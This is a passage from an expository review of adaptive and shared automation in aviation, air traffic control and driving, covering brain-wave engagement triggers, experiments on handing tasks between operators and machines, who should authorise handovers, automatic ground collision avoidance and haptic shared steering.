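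### A brain-wave engagement index

The best-known physiological trigger comes from Alan Pope and his colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, who published it in 1995. Electrodes on the scalp record small changes in voltage, and software separates the signal by frequency and calculates its power in each band. Theta waves have roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha waves 8 to 13, and beta waves more than 13. Beta power tends to be higher in alert people, while alpha and theta power tend to rise as people relax or grow drowsy. The index is therefore

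engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose an operator is steering a cursor onto a target by hand, with a beta power of 12, an alpha power of 14 and a theta power of 10, in microvolts squared. Her engagement is 12 ÷ (14 + 10) = 0.50. The machine then takes over the steering. After she has watched it for ten minutes, her beta power has fallen to 9, while alpha has risen to 18 and theta to 12. Her engagement is now 9 ÷ (18 + 12) = 0.30.

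A simple switching rule sets a limit of 0.40 on the engagement index. When the index falls below the limit, steering returns to the operator, and when it rises above the limit, the machine takes over again. Engineers call this negative feedback because each switch is meant to reverse the change in engagement. Pope's group used the rule to test the index. If an index tracks engagement, control should switch more often under this rule than under the reverse one, which gives an operator whose engagement is falling even less to do.

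The index can be calculated exactly, but its interpretation is uncertain because theta power at the front of the head can also rise with hard mental effort. The index might therefore fall in someone who is concentrating, and the rule would then give more work to a person who already had plenty.

### Why the loop lags and oscillates

A blink or a clenched jaw can disturb a single reading, so a practical system has to average readings over time. Suppose it averages the index over the last 40 seconds, and the operator's engagement drops suddenly from 0.50 to 0.30. Ten seconds later, the average is still 0.45 because it includes 30 seconds of readings from before the drop. It reaches 0.40, the level that triggers a change, 20 seconds after the drop.

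The operator then gets the steering back. Suppose her engagement recovers at once. The average still includes the 20 seconds of low readings, so she keeps the task for about another 20 seconds before the machine takes over. If her attention drifts again as soon as she has nothing to do, the same delay passes before she gets the task back. The task then keeps changing hands about every 20 seconds, even though the system is working as designed.

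Using two separate limits slows the switching. If steering returns to the operator only below 0.35 and goes to the machine only above 0.45, the same operator gets a change about every 30 seconds. But the system then takes 30 seconds instead of 20 to first respond to her loss of engagement. A minimum period between changes, such as two minutes, would prevent rapid switching altogether, but it would sometimes leave the wrong arrangement in place for that long.

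Real engagement doesn't jump between two values, and a real system would oscillate less regularly. Frequent switching may still do harm. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, a steering task switched between manual and automatic control 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, and a preliminary analysis found that performance was worse with more switches. In half the sessions the participants chose when to switch, so some may have switched more often because they were already struggling.

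### Changing who does the work, or how it reaches the operator

Handing over a task is only one way for a system to adapt. In 2012, Karen Feigh, Michael Dorneich and Caroline Hayes published a taxonomy of four kinds of adaptation. The examples here apply it to the air traffic controller.

| What the system changes | Example when the controller is busy |
|---|---|
| Function allocation | The software takes over conflict detection |
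| Task scheduling | A routine message waits until she has finished giving an instruction |
| Interaction | A spoken warning replaces a line of text |
| Content | The display leaves out details of aircraft that are leaving her sector |

Only a change in function allocation alters who does the work. If the system delays a message, the controller still reads it and acts on it, so she keeps practising that part of the job and never has to take it back from a machine. Her work may still suffer if the system hides the wrong aircraft or delays a message that turns out to be urgent. But evidence that a better-timed message helps her does not show that she would cope with losing and regaining a whole task.

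Morrison's collection uses an earlier and narrower scheme. A system can allocate a whole task, partition it so that the operator keeps part, or transform it, for instance by letting the pilot give commands by voice instead of by hand. Designers can choose the kind of change separately from the trigger. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu varied the two independently. The trigger was either performance or heart rate, and the system either moved the complete task or transformed part of it.

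### Ten minutes of manual control

The experiments most relevant to mutual preservation returned an automated task to human control. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a laboratory simulation in which a person handles several cockpit-like tasks at once. Participants manually kept a cursor on a target and balanced fuel between tanks, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to catch.

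Morrison's collection describes an earlier experiment in which non-pilots caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves, but only about 32 per cent of those the automation missed. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell from about 70 per cent to about 55 per cent.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a remedy for poor monitoring of automation over three half-hour sessions. One group got the gauge task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, whatever their results. Participants in another group got it back only if their own monitoring had fallen short of a criterion. After the ten minutes, the machine resumed the task. In a comparison group, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

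All the groups did poorly for the first 40 minutes. The two groups given a manual period caught significantly more of the automation's failures after it. Morrison's collection has an early account, evidently of the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots and a criterion of 57 per cent. Detection averaged about 35 per cent before the manual period. In the first ten minutes after it, the two groups that had received it caught about 60 per cent of the failures, while the comparison group caught about 30 per cent.

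The advantage then shrank. In another experiment, participants took the gauges back twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, and their monitoring stayed better overall than before the first return. The experimenters suggested that designers could choose how often to return the task based on how well people need to monitor.

The experiment shows that a period of manual work improves later monitoring. It did not compare adaptive automation with an equal amount of fixed automation, because the comparison participants had ten minutes more automation than the others. It also gives little reason to think that the timing of the manual period has to depend on performance, since people who got the task back on a timetable did about as well as those who got it back because of their results. Average detection was 35 per cent and the criterion was 57, so most people in the performance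 group probably got the manual period anyway.

These results support Bainbridge's suggestion that operators have some hands-on control in every shift, at least for monitoring during an afternoon in a laboratory. They provide much less evidence about manual skill, which fades over months.

### Level and timing together

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, asked how the timing of automation combines with its level. Thirty people did a changing control task while monitoring a gauge. Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, apparently describes the same experiment.

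The experiment used five levels of automation, from batch processing, as in the coloured-box task, to full automation. The computer's help alternated with manual control, taking up 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time.

The level of automation affected situation awareness and performance of the main task much more than the timing did. The timing mattered more for workload and gauge monitoring. When the computer helped for more of the time, people had more attention to spare and monitored the gauge better. The level that was best for the main task did not give its best results when combined with the most automated time, so the benefits of level and timing did not simply add up.

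The changes followed a schedule rather than responding to the operator. The experiment also varied the share of time that was automated. It therefore tested how much automation to give and at what level, but not whether matching automation to the operator's state would help.

### Supervising several uninhabited vehicles

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets seen by an uninhabited aircraft, with six seconds for each, and dealt with seven stops by a ground vehicle, which stopped when it reached an area of interest or met an obstacle. They also answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever they noticed a unit had moved on the map.

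The adaptive system used the map to decide whether to switch on an aid that identified targets automatically. Each mission contained eight moves on the map. After the first four, about halfway through the mission, the system switched the aid on if the participant had noticed fewer than half of them, and left it on until the end. In the fixed condition, the aid came on at the same point for everybody, and in the manual condition it never came on. Participants saw a message when the aid came on.

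| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign in the second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive aid did better than fixed aid on all four measures, though the difference in awareness was not statistically significant. On map changes, the gain from 42.9 to 57.8 per cent is an improvement of about 35 per cent, but the article reports it as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another.

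The adaptive system rarely treated participants differently, although Parasuraman and colleagues credit its advantage to its sensitivity to individuals. When the radio task was hard, the trigger switched on the aid for every participant in every mission. When the task was easy, three participants went without the aid in their first mission and one in the second. In the other 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people got the same aid at the same moment as in the fixed condition. The statistical results did not change when the researchers left out the participants who had gone without the aid.

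The two conditions therefore had almost the same amount of automation, as a fair comparison requires, but they were also almost the same in every other respect the article describes. If so, tailoring the aid to the individual can hardly explain a difference of 15 percentage points. Chance is one possible explanation, with sixteen people and only four map changes in each half of a mission. The limit of 50 per cent was also too high to separate people. In a preliminary experiment without the aid, average detection ranged from about 9 to 44 per cent across conditions, so nearly everyone was bound to fall below the limit.

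The 13 participants who received the aid in their first easy mission also caught up with the three who did not, which the researchers describe as levelling performance between people. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people selected for a low score on four events tend to score closer to the average on the next four.

In research on air traffic control, Hilburn compared workload under a schedule that switched between manual and automated control with workload under fixed manual and fixed automated schedules. When traffic was heavy, pupil size, a sign of mental effort, was about the same under the two fixed schedules, perhaps because it could not rise any further. He concluded that shifting tasks during the work can keep workload manageable. But a schedule that is always manual or always automated cannot have the same amount of automation as one that changes.

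A better test would use yoking, which replays one participant's automation changes to another. The experimenter records when the adaptive system switched the aid on and off for the first participant, then switches it at the same times for the second, regardless of how she is doing. Both get the same amount of automation and the same number of interruptions, but only the first participant's are fitted to her state. Morrison's collection describes using yoking to compare changes made by the computer with changes made by the operator, so the method has been available since the early 1990s.

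### More automation as a cure for automation

Critics object that adaptive automation tries to solve a problem of automation by adding more automation. The operator has to learn several arrangements instead of one, plus a rule for moving between them, and keep track of which tasks are hers at the moment. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that this could make systems less predictable. Woods had already seen the problem in his work with Sarter on mode confusion. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge the concern in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007).

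The loop can also misjudge the operator, and somebody has to notice when it does, just as somebody has to notice when Bainbridge's alarms fail. The ironies that Hollnagel and Dekker found in training, procedures and design suggest that measures meant to make automated systems safer can create problems of their own. An adaptive system could easily do the same by giving the operator a message to read and a change to understand when they have the least attention to spare.

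Some evidence supports the objection. Morrison's collection describes a version of the gauge task in which the automation handled some malfunctions and the participant handled the rest. Participants had to notice each malfunction and then decide whether it was theirs to handle, a decision they did not have to make when the automation did the whole task. Sharing the task raised their workload and left them with a relatively poor idea of how well the automation was performing.

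Other results favor adaptive automation, but they come from sessions with only one or two clearly marked changes. In another experiment in the collection, 24 non-pilots worked manually for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten, and then manually for ten more. Their performance did not suffer when they returned to manual control. Participants in the 2009 experiment rated their workload lower with the adaptive aid than with none, even though they had to take in a message about it. Neither experiment shows how people would cope with a system that may switch every half minute.

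A designer can also limit the confusion by announcing each change, restricting how often changes happen and using a rule the operator can remember. Letting the operator make or approve the changes also reduces surprises, but it gives her one more thing to manage.

The objection is strongest against elaborate estimates of the operator's state. A timetable that returns the gauges to the operator for ten minutes in every hour needs no electrodes, cannot oscillate, and is easy to learn. A designer who wants to replace it with a brain-wave index should be able to show that the index does better with the same amount of manual work, and none of the 1996, 2004 and 2009 experiments shows that. The case for adaptation is better in principle for overload, because sudden emergencies cannot be scheduled. Even then, a critical event such as an engine fire may be a good enough trigger without measuring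 the pilot.

### Thirty years on, in aviation

Recent research has done less to settle these questions than its volume suggests. Vogl and colleagues searched four databases for work on adaptive automation in aviation published between 2014 and 2023. They found 2,555 records, nearly half of them duplicates. After screening, 133 articles remained, but most were literature reviews, design proposals or philosophical papers that mentioned monitoring the operator as a possibility. Only 13 used an adaptive application.

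Several of those 13 did not test a change in who does the work. One tested holographic checklists for a pilot flying alone, another examined whether explanations made pilots trust a flight planner, and another used joystick movements to predict when pilots would become disoriented. In Feigh's terms, these concern displays or content, or only the estimating step of the loop. The air traffic control system triggered by brain activity is closer to the original idea, and according to Vogl and colleagues it improved performance and reduced workload.

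The reviewers found the systems too varied to compare directly for efficiency, so they collected 40 recommendations from the articles and condensed them, by their own judgement, into ten. The first is to monitor the pilot's workload, fatigue and awareness in real time and adjust who does which tasks accordingly. Others are to keep manual intervention available and to return to manual control periodically. The experiments on the engine gauges give fairly direct support for periodic manual control, but adjusting tasks to the pilot's mental state has not yet been convincingly compared with following a fixed schedule. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues have since turned to experiments on how the handover itself should work (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 2025).

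## Who should decide a handover

Even with a perfect measure of the operator's workload, designers would still have to decide whether the machine should be allowed to take over a task without asking her. Researchers call automation adaptable when only the operator can change its share of the work, and adaptive when the system can change it too, though some designs fall in between.

### From the operator's choice to the machine's

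An air traffic controller may have software that can search for conflicts between aircraft. If she alone decides when to use it, she always knows whether she or the software is searching. This arrangement suits her responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. But she has to notice that she is falling behind, and hand over the search, when she has the least attention to spare.

The system could instead monitor the traffic and light up a button to propose a handover when it estimates that she needs help. The handover happens only if she presses the button. She no longer has to keep track of her own workload, and no handover takes her by surprise. But each proposal interrupts her, and if she is too busy to answer, she gets no help.

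A system that announces a handover and goes ahead unless she objects within ten seconds would help her even then. The risk is that she misses the announcement. If she does, little harm is done when the software takes over the search, because both of them search for a while, but when the software hands the search back, nobody is searching. A designer could reasonably let silence count as consent when the machine takes a task, but not when it returns one.

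A system that reassigns tasks without consulting the operator is the fastest option and spares her a decision, but she may have to work out afterwards which tasks are still hers.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a trade-off in which automation is less predictable if the computer decides, but operators have more work if they decide. Operators who value their manual expertise may also reject a computer that decides for them. The article recommends that the first adaptive systems for military use either ask permission or announce an action and take it unless overridden, and that they act without permission only to protect the crew. It treats both asking permission and allowing a veto as leaving authority with the operator. This overstates the authority a veto provides, since an operator may have no time to use it.

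### The work of asking for help

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, studied the two extremes of system-controlled and operator-controlled handovers with students running the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Only the cursor-steering task could pass between participant and machine. In one experiment, the brain-wave engagement index controlled the handovers. In the other, participants pressed the space bar to automate the steering for ten seconds.

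The researchers analysed data from 36 participants in each experiment. Half controlled the changes, and the rest were their yoked partners. To measure awareness, the researchers blanked the screen after each 15-minute trial and had participants report the readings on five instruments.

| Who controlled the steering changes | Workload, out of 100 | Fuel-balancing error | Instruments recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
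| Participant's own brain waves | 58.6 | 160 | 68% |
| Yoked partner's brain waves | 63.3 | 146 | 61% |
| Participant, by pressing a key | 73.5 | 183 | 64% |
| Yoked partner, by pressing a key | 60.5 | 128 | 71% |

In the key-press experiment, participants who had to ask for automation reported a significantly higher workload and balanced the fuel significantly worse than partners who got the same automation without asking. This is probably because they also had to judge when they needed help and request it.

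Participants who pressed the key for automated steering most often also steered worst. Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to use it distracted them, but people who were already steering badly had more reason to ask for help. Most participants automated the steering only about 7 per cent of the time, so a system that waits for requests may go largely unused.

The brain-wave experiment is the kind of yoked test that the better-known studies of adaptive automation lacked. Participants whose own brain waves controlled the changes did not perform significantly better than their yoked partners on any task, and their workload was not significantly lower. There was one effect on awareness, among participants whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency. They recalled relatively few instruments when yoked, but not when the system followed their own brain waves.

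Bailey and colleagues also found that workload was about 20 per cent lower for the brain-wave users than for the key pressers. According to the published article's abstract, the brain-wave users were also more aware of the instruments. In a manuscript of the study, however, the gap in awareness was four percentage points, and only the difference in workload was significant.

This comparison is across two experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to one system or the other, and the two groups may have had different amounts of automation. But the yoked groups in the two experiments reported similar workloads, which makes it less likely that one set of students found the tasks harder. The workload advantage is therefore fairly credible, but the awareness advantage is much less so.

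### Asking aviators for consent

Vogl and colleagues tested proposals in an experiment on handovers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions on a version of the same task battery. The system estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way, without sensors on the aviator. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the system selected a task to return to the aviator.

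In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest the handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the system made the handover itself, and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. The researchers also compared a transparent display, which showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, with an opaque one that showed only the switches.

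The table gives average scores. Higher is better in every row except workload, and the first three rows are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
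| Radio task, out of 100 | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The aviators' comprehension was much better with voluntary handovers. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with one factor after other known sources of variation are set aside, was .63 for comprehension and .58 for the ten awareness measures combined (p < .001 for both). The aviators also did far better on the radio task with voluntary handovers, which had no significant overall effect on workload.

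The comprehension questions may have exaggerated the gain. One was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which a pilot who had operated the switches himself could more easily remember. Knowing this is useful to a pilot, but it does not show that he understood the state of his fuel. Perception was somewhat worse with voluntary handovers.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers also led aviators to rely on the automation more appropriately. The combined trust measures differed significantly (p = .002, effect size .34), but the direct measure of reliance and the trust questionnaire did not. The only single measure that did was how long aviators looked at the fuel task while the machine was doing it, and they looked less when they had agreed to the handover. The researchers interpret this as well-judged trust, but it could also be complacency, because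 they had set the automation to score only about 80 per cent on that task.

Their recommendation to use opaque displays for normal operations is harder to accept. They report that transparency raised workload and impaired both comprehension and projection. Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, but their own averages show better projection, multitasking and monitoring of warning lights with it, and almost no difference in self-rated workload.

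The claim about workload is based on a statistical composite of ten measures. Only two of those measures differed significantly on their own, and both favour the transparent display. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment gives little reason to hide the information. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the system made its decisions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of showing them the information.

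The study is small, and its simple desktop tasks lack the stress and motion of flight. Its forced condition was extreme, since aviators could neither refuse a handover nor take a task back. The results might have been closer if the aviators had been able to reverse changes they disliked. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies and give crews a clear reason for each one and a quick way to resume control.

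### Asking and answering are different jobs

The students did better without control over the automation and the aviators did better with it, perhaps because they were given different kinds of control. The students had to notice for themselves when they needed help, whereas the aviators only had to answer a suggestion. The students also got just ten seconds of automation per key press, so a minute of relief took six presses.

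The studies also measured awareness differently. Bailey and colleagues tested perception by asking for instrument readings, and the key pressers recalled slightly fewer than their partners, though the difference was not significant. The aviators also scored lower on perception when they made the decisions. Both sets of results would fit the possibility that making decisions about the automation takes some attention away from the instruments but gives the operator a better idea of who is doing what.

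Researchers could separate these explanations in one experiment. They would randomly assign operators either to request automation unaided or to respond to proposals for it. Each operator would have a yoked partner who received the same changes but had no control over them. The automation would last ten seconds for some pairs and until someone cancelled it for others.

If the students' workload came from having to watch for signs that they needed help, it should fall as soon as the system starts making proposals. If it came from repeating the request, longer periods of automation should reduce it even without proposals. Any remaining difference in workload between operators who answer proposals and their yoked partners would come from having to give consent. The awareness questions would have to cover the process as well as the automation, so that remembering one's own key presses is not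 mistaken for understanding the flight.

### Calling a play

Operators can also make fewer, larger decisions. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman propose that people should delegate to machines much as supervisors delegate to staff. Their Playbook design borrows from team sports, where a captain calls a play that sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour, and the players work out the rest.

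For an operator to choose how much to delegate to a machine, the two need a shared breakdown of each task into smaller ones. Watching a building, for example, might consist of choosing an uninhabited aircraft, flying it there and keeping its camera on the entrance. An operator could give the machine only a goal, such as watching a warehouse until three o'clock. She could also require the aircraft with the infrared camera, forbid flying over a nearby school, or put saving fuel ahead of arriving early. If she had time, she could draw the route herself and leave only the flying to the machine.

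*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, a system that lets one operator control several uninhabited air, ground and sea vehicles. When the operator calls a play for air surveillance of a building, a software agent recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors.

With one play, the operator can hand over several tasks for many minutes, so she makes far fewer decisions than the students who had to renew their request every ten seconds. She can also decide later handovers in advance, for instance by telling the aircraft to return control to her if the camera loses sight of the entrance. The aircraft then acts without asking her, but it follows a rule she chose when she had time to think.

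The evidence for plays is encouraging but limited. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) ran three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, setting routes by hand, or doing both. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* calls this evidence preliminary and says researchers still need to find out whether the benefits hold under high workload and stress.

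Plays also depend on designers and operators foreseeing the situation. An operator who has called the same play a hundred times may not notice that it does not quite fit today, or may be out of practice at directing the vehicles by hand.

### When there is no time to ask

The principle of human-centred automation is that people should have final authority over the machines for which they are responsible. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argues that a machine may sometimes need authority to act without their consent, and he thinks the principle allows this where it would improve safety or reduce harm.

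One case he has analysed is an engine failure as an airliner accelerates for take-off. Below a certain speed the crew can still stop safely, and above it they have to take off. If the engine fails just before that speed, they have perhaps a second to notice and choose. A crew that hesitates and then brakes may run off the end of the runway. A computer could choose and act within that second, but not if it had to ask the pilots for permission first. Giving the pilots a veto would not help much either, because they would need the same second to decide whether to use it.

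The argument applies when the operator cannot use her authority in time and waiting for her would probably lead to an outcome she would not have chosen, even if the machine's judgement is generally no better than hers. It also covers operators who cannot respond at all, such as pilots who have passed out after a loss of cabin pressure.

The machine still has to detect the emergency correctly. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without the pilots' approval, but it was responding to a faulty sensor. Inagaki himself examines how drivers may trust assistance systems too much. A driver who expects the car to brake may leave less distance to the car in front, losing some of the safety the system was meant to add.

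### Pulling up without permission

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American fighter aircraft is a practical test of Inagaki's argument. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Taiwanese news report *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026), the system warns the pilot when it predicts a collision, and if the pilot does not react, it turns the aircraft and pulls it up.

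Under design rules from the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and must then manoeuvre automatically. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early rescue in which a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system pulled the aircraft out a split second before impact. Because the system activates so late, the pilot has almost all the time in which he could still save himself.

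*Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee F-16 pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) flew the recovery. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the system, so it acts unless a conscious pilot vetoes it. The trainee was unable to do so and would have died if the system had required his consent.

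The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying aircraft into the ground while still under control, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents.

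The 98 per cent figure is the system's claimed capability, not a count of accidents avoided. Counts of aircraft saved depend on investigators' judgement of what would otherwise have happened, and they leave out any unnecessary interventions. Some unconscious pilots wake in time to recover by themselves. NOWnews describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who passed out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's calls woke him. But the system intervenes only at the last moment, which would normally give such a pilot time to recover first, so most of the rescues credited to it are probably real.

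The system can fail too. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without it crashed into the sea, and many people asked whether it would have saved the pilot. A former F-16 instructor warned against assuming so, because the system relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed. Taiwan is still preparing to install it, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two types of jet.

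Avoiding a collision with the ground is an unusually favourable case for letting a machine act alone. The system can calculate when it must act from the aircraft's path and the terrain. The right response is nearly always to climb, and the pilot can resume control afterwards. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil an attack, but it will seldom endanger the aircraft.

When software takes over conflict detection because it estimates that an air traffic controller is overloaded, the estimate may be wrong, and there is no calculable deadline for acting. If the software takes over when it should not have, the controller may lose track of the traffic without realising it. She is awake and at her desk, so the system can ask her before it takes over.

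## Working at the same time: shared control and joint activity

When software takes over conflict detection from an air traffic controller, only one of them does the task at any moment. Researchers call this traded control. In shared control, the operator and the machine act on the same control task at the same time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) trace this distinction to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report.

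*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) limits the term "shared control" to tasks that either the person or the machine could perform alone under ideal conditions. A buzzer that warns of lane departure does not count, because the driver still does all the steering. Its examples include a robotic arm for joint replacement. The surgeon moves the arm by hand to cut the bone, and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area.

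### A motor on the steering wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the machine both apply force to one steering wheel, whose position still sets the car's direction. A motor turns the wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated, and the driver can push with or against the motor. Because the driver is holding the wheel, they can feel what the machine is doing instead of reading it from a display, which brings the arrangement close to an embodiment relation.

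Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, cite a description of the motor as a virtual spring that ties the steering wheel to a moving target. In its simplest form,

total torque = driver's torque + K × (machine's target angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). The gain K, or the stiffness of the spring, sets how much authority the machine has.

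Suppose the road bends left and a lane-keeping system calculates a steering angle of 10 degrees, but the driver wants to go straight into an exit. His arms also act like a spring, pushing back with 0.4 N·m for every degree the wheel moves from straight ahead. If we ignore friction and the pull of the tyres, the wheel settles where the driver's torque and the system's torque cancel.

| Gain K (N·m per degree) | Angle at which the wheel settles | Torque from each side | Torque the driver would need to keep the wheel straight |
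|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 N·m | 0 N·m |
| 0.1 | 2° | 0.8 N·m | 1 N·m |
| 0.4 | 5° | 2 N·m | 4 N·m |
| 1.6 | 8° | 3.2 N·m | 16 N·m |

With a gain of zero, the driver steers manually. When the gain equals the stiffness of his arms, the wheel settles halfway between the two angles. At a gain of 1.6, it settles closer to the machine's angle, and with a much higher gain the car would in effect steer itself. The driver can bring the wheel closer to his own angle by tensing his arms. If he raised their stiffness to 1.6 against a gain of 0.4, the wheel would settle at 2 degrees instead of 5.

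Designers can also limit the motor's torque. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* and *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, both from 2020, describe simulators with a limit of 5 N·m, so that a driver could always override the guidance. The second simulator's steering system could otherwise have delivered 70 N·m. With this limit, the driver in the last row of the table could keep the wheel straight with 5 N·m instead of 16.

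The gain can vary. Frank Flemisch, Kenneth Goodrich and their colleagues took horse riding as their model. A rider can keep a loose rein, letting the horse find the way while feeling what it is doing, or tighten the rein to take more control. In their flight simulator, the gain was high in loose-rein mode and lower in tight-rein mode. A pilot could switch to tight rein with a firm, sustained input. Flemisch's group extended the idea to cars, but Abbink and colleagues noted in 2011 that little experimental evaluation had appeared.

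Another form of shared control, called input mixing, combines the operator's input with the computer's after the operator has moved the controls. A driver might turn the steering wheel ten degrees, and the computer might add its own correction and steer the car as if he had turned it six. Abbink and colleagues (2018) object that this gives the computer the final authority over steering and, without added feedback, hides its contribution from the driver.

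### When driver and machine disagree

Most experiments compare haptic guidance with unaided driving. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, reviewed by Abbink and colleagues, guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29 per cent. But when the experimenters put obstacles in the path the automation was following, drivers worked harder at the wheel and hit more obstacles with guidance than without it, even though the gain had been kept low to make lane changes possible.

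*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) uses a simulated driver to study two kinds of conflict between driver and machine. In the first, their intended manoeuvres differ, for instance when the machine steers out to overtake and the driver wants to stay in lane. In the second, both are overtaking, but along different paths.

Abbink's group at Delft University of Technology encountered the second kind in a lane-keeping system they had designed to cut corners as people do. The system increased its gain as the car approached the edge of the lane. Drivers kept to the lane better with less steering activity, but they sometimes still fought the wheel because they preferred a different path from the one the system followed.

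When the driver and the machine disagreed about the manoeuvre, the group let the driver's force change the machine's target. A driver who pushed towards the next lane felt some resistance, as if pushing the car over a small hill, and then the system began guiding the driver along the new lane. Using the indicator reduced this resistance. Drivers could change lanes comfortably and kept the benefits of lane-keeping support.

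A third design helped drivers avoid an obstacle that appeared suddenly. The system reduced the stiffness of the wheel around the angle that led straight into the obstacle, and could make it negative, so that the driver needed effort to keep heading toward it. The driver chose which side to pass on, and the system then helped steer that way. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this support and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than without it.

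These results are good evidence that a well-designed wheel can help in the situations its designers had in mind, but weaker evidence about other situations. In 2018, Abbink and colleagues called the usual way of testing shared control, including their own, "rather self-confirming", because researchers tested each system on the task they had built it for.

### When the guidance stops

A driver who gets used to the motor's help may steer wrongly when it stops, an error researchers call an after-effect. Suppose a bend requires 2 N·m of steering torque and the motor supplies 1.2, so the driver supplies only 0.8. If the motor cuts out, 0.8 N·m is too little, and the car drifts towards the outside of the bend until the driver corrects it.

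Researchers at Delft tested for after-effects with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove the same winding road five times at 100 kilometres an hour, once unaided and once with each of four kinds of guidance. Two kinds were continuous, one twice as strong as the other, and two came on only when the system predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the lane centre. Participants knew the guidance might fail, and it stopped without warning after about six and a half minutes, just before a bend.

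All four kinds of guidance prevented large steering errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers found the weaker version more satisfying than the simpler of the two half-metre systems. But only continuous guidance produced after-effects when it stopped. These were brief, and no one had driven with guidance for more than a few minutes at a time. The experiment therefore shows that drivers adapt their steering to the motor, but not that they lose skill over months.

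### Engagement or dependence?

A driver who feels every correction through the steering wheel might notice a wrong turn sooner than one watching a display. Abbink and colleagues expected haptic guidance to help drivers preserve their skills and catch the machine's errors, but acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had proved it. The 2018 article still reported no solid evidence that shared control avoids the known problems of traded control.

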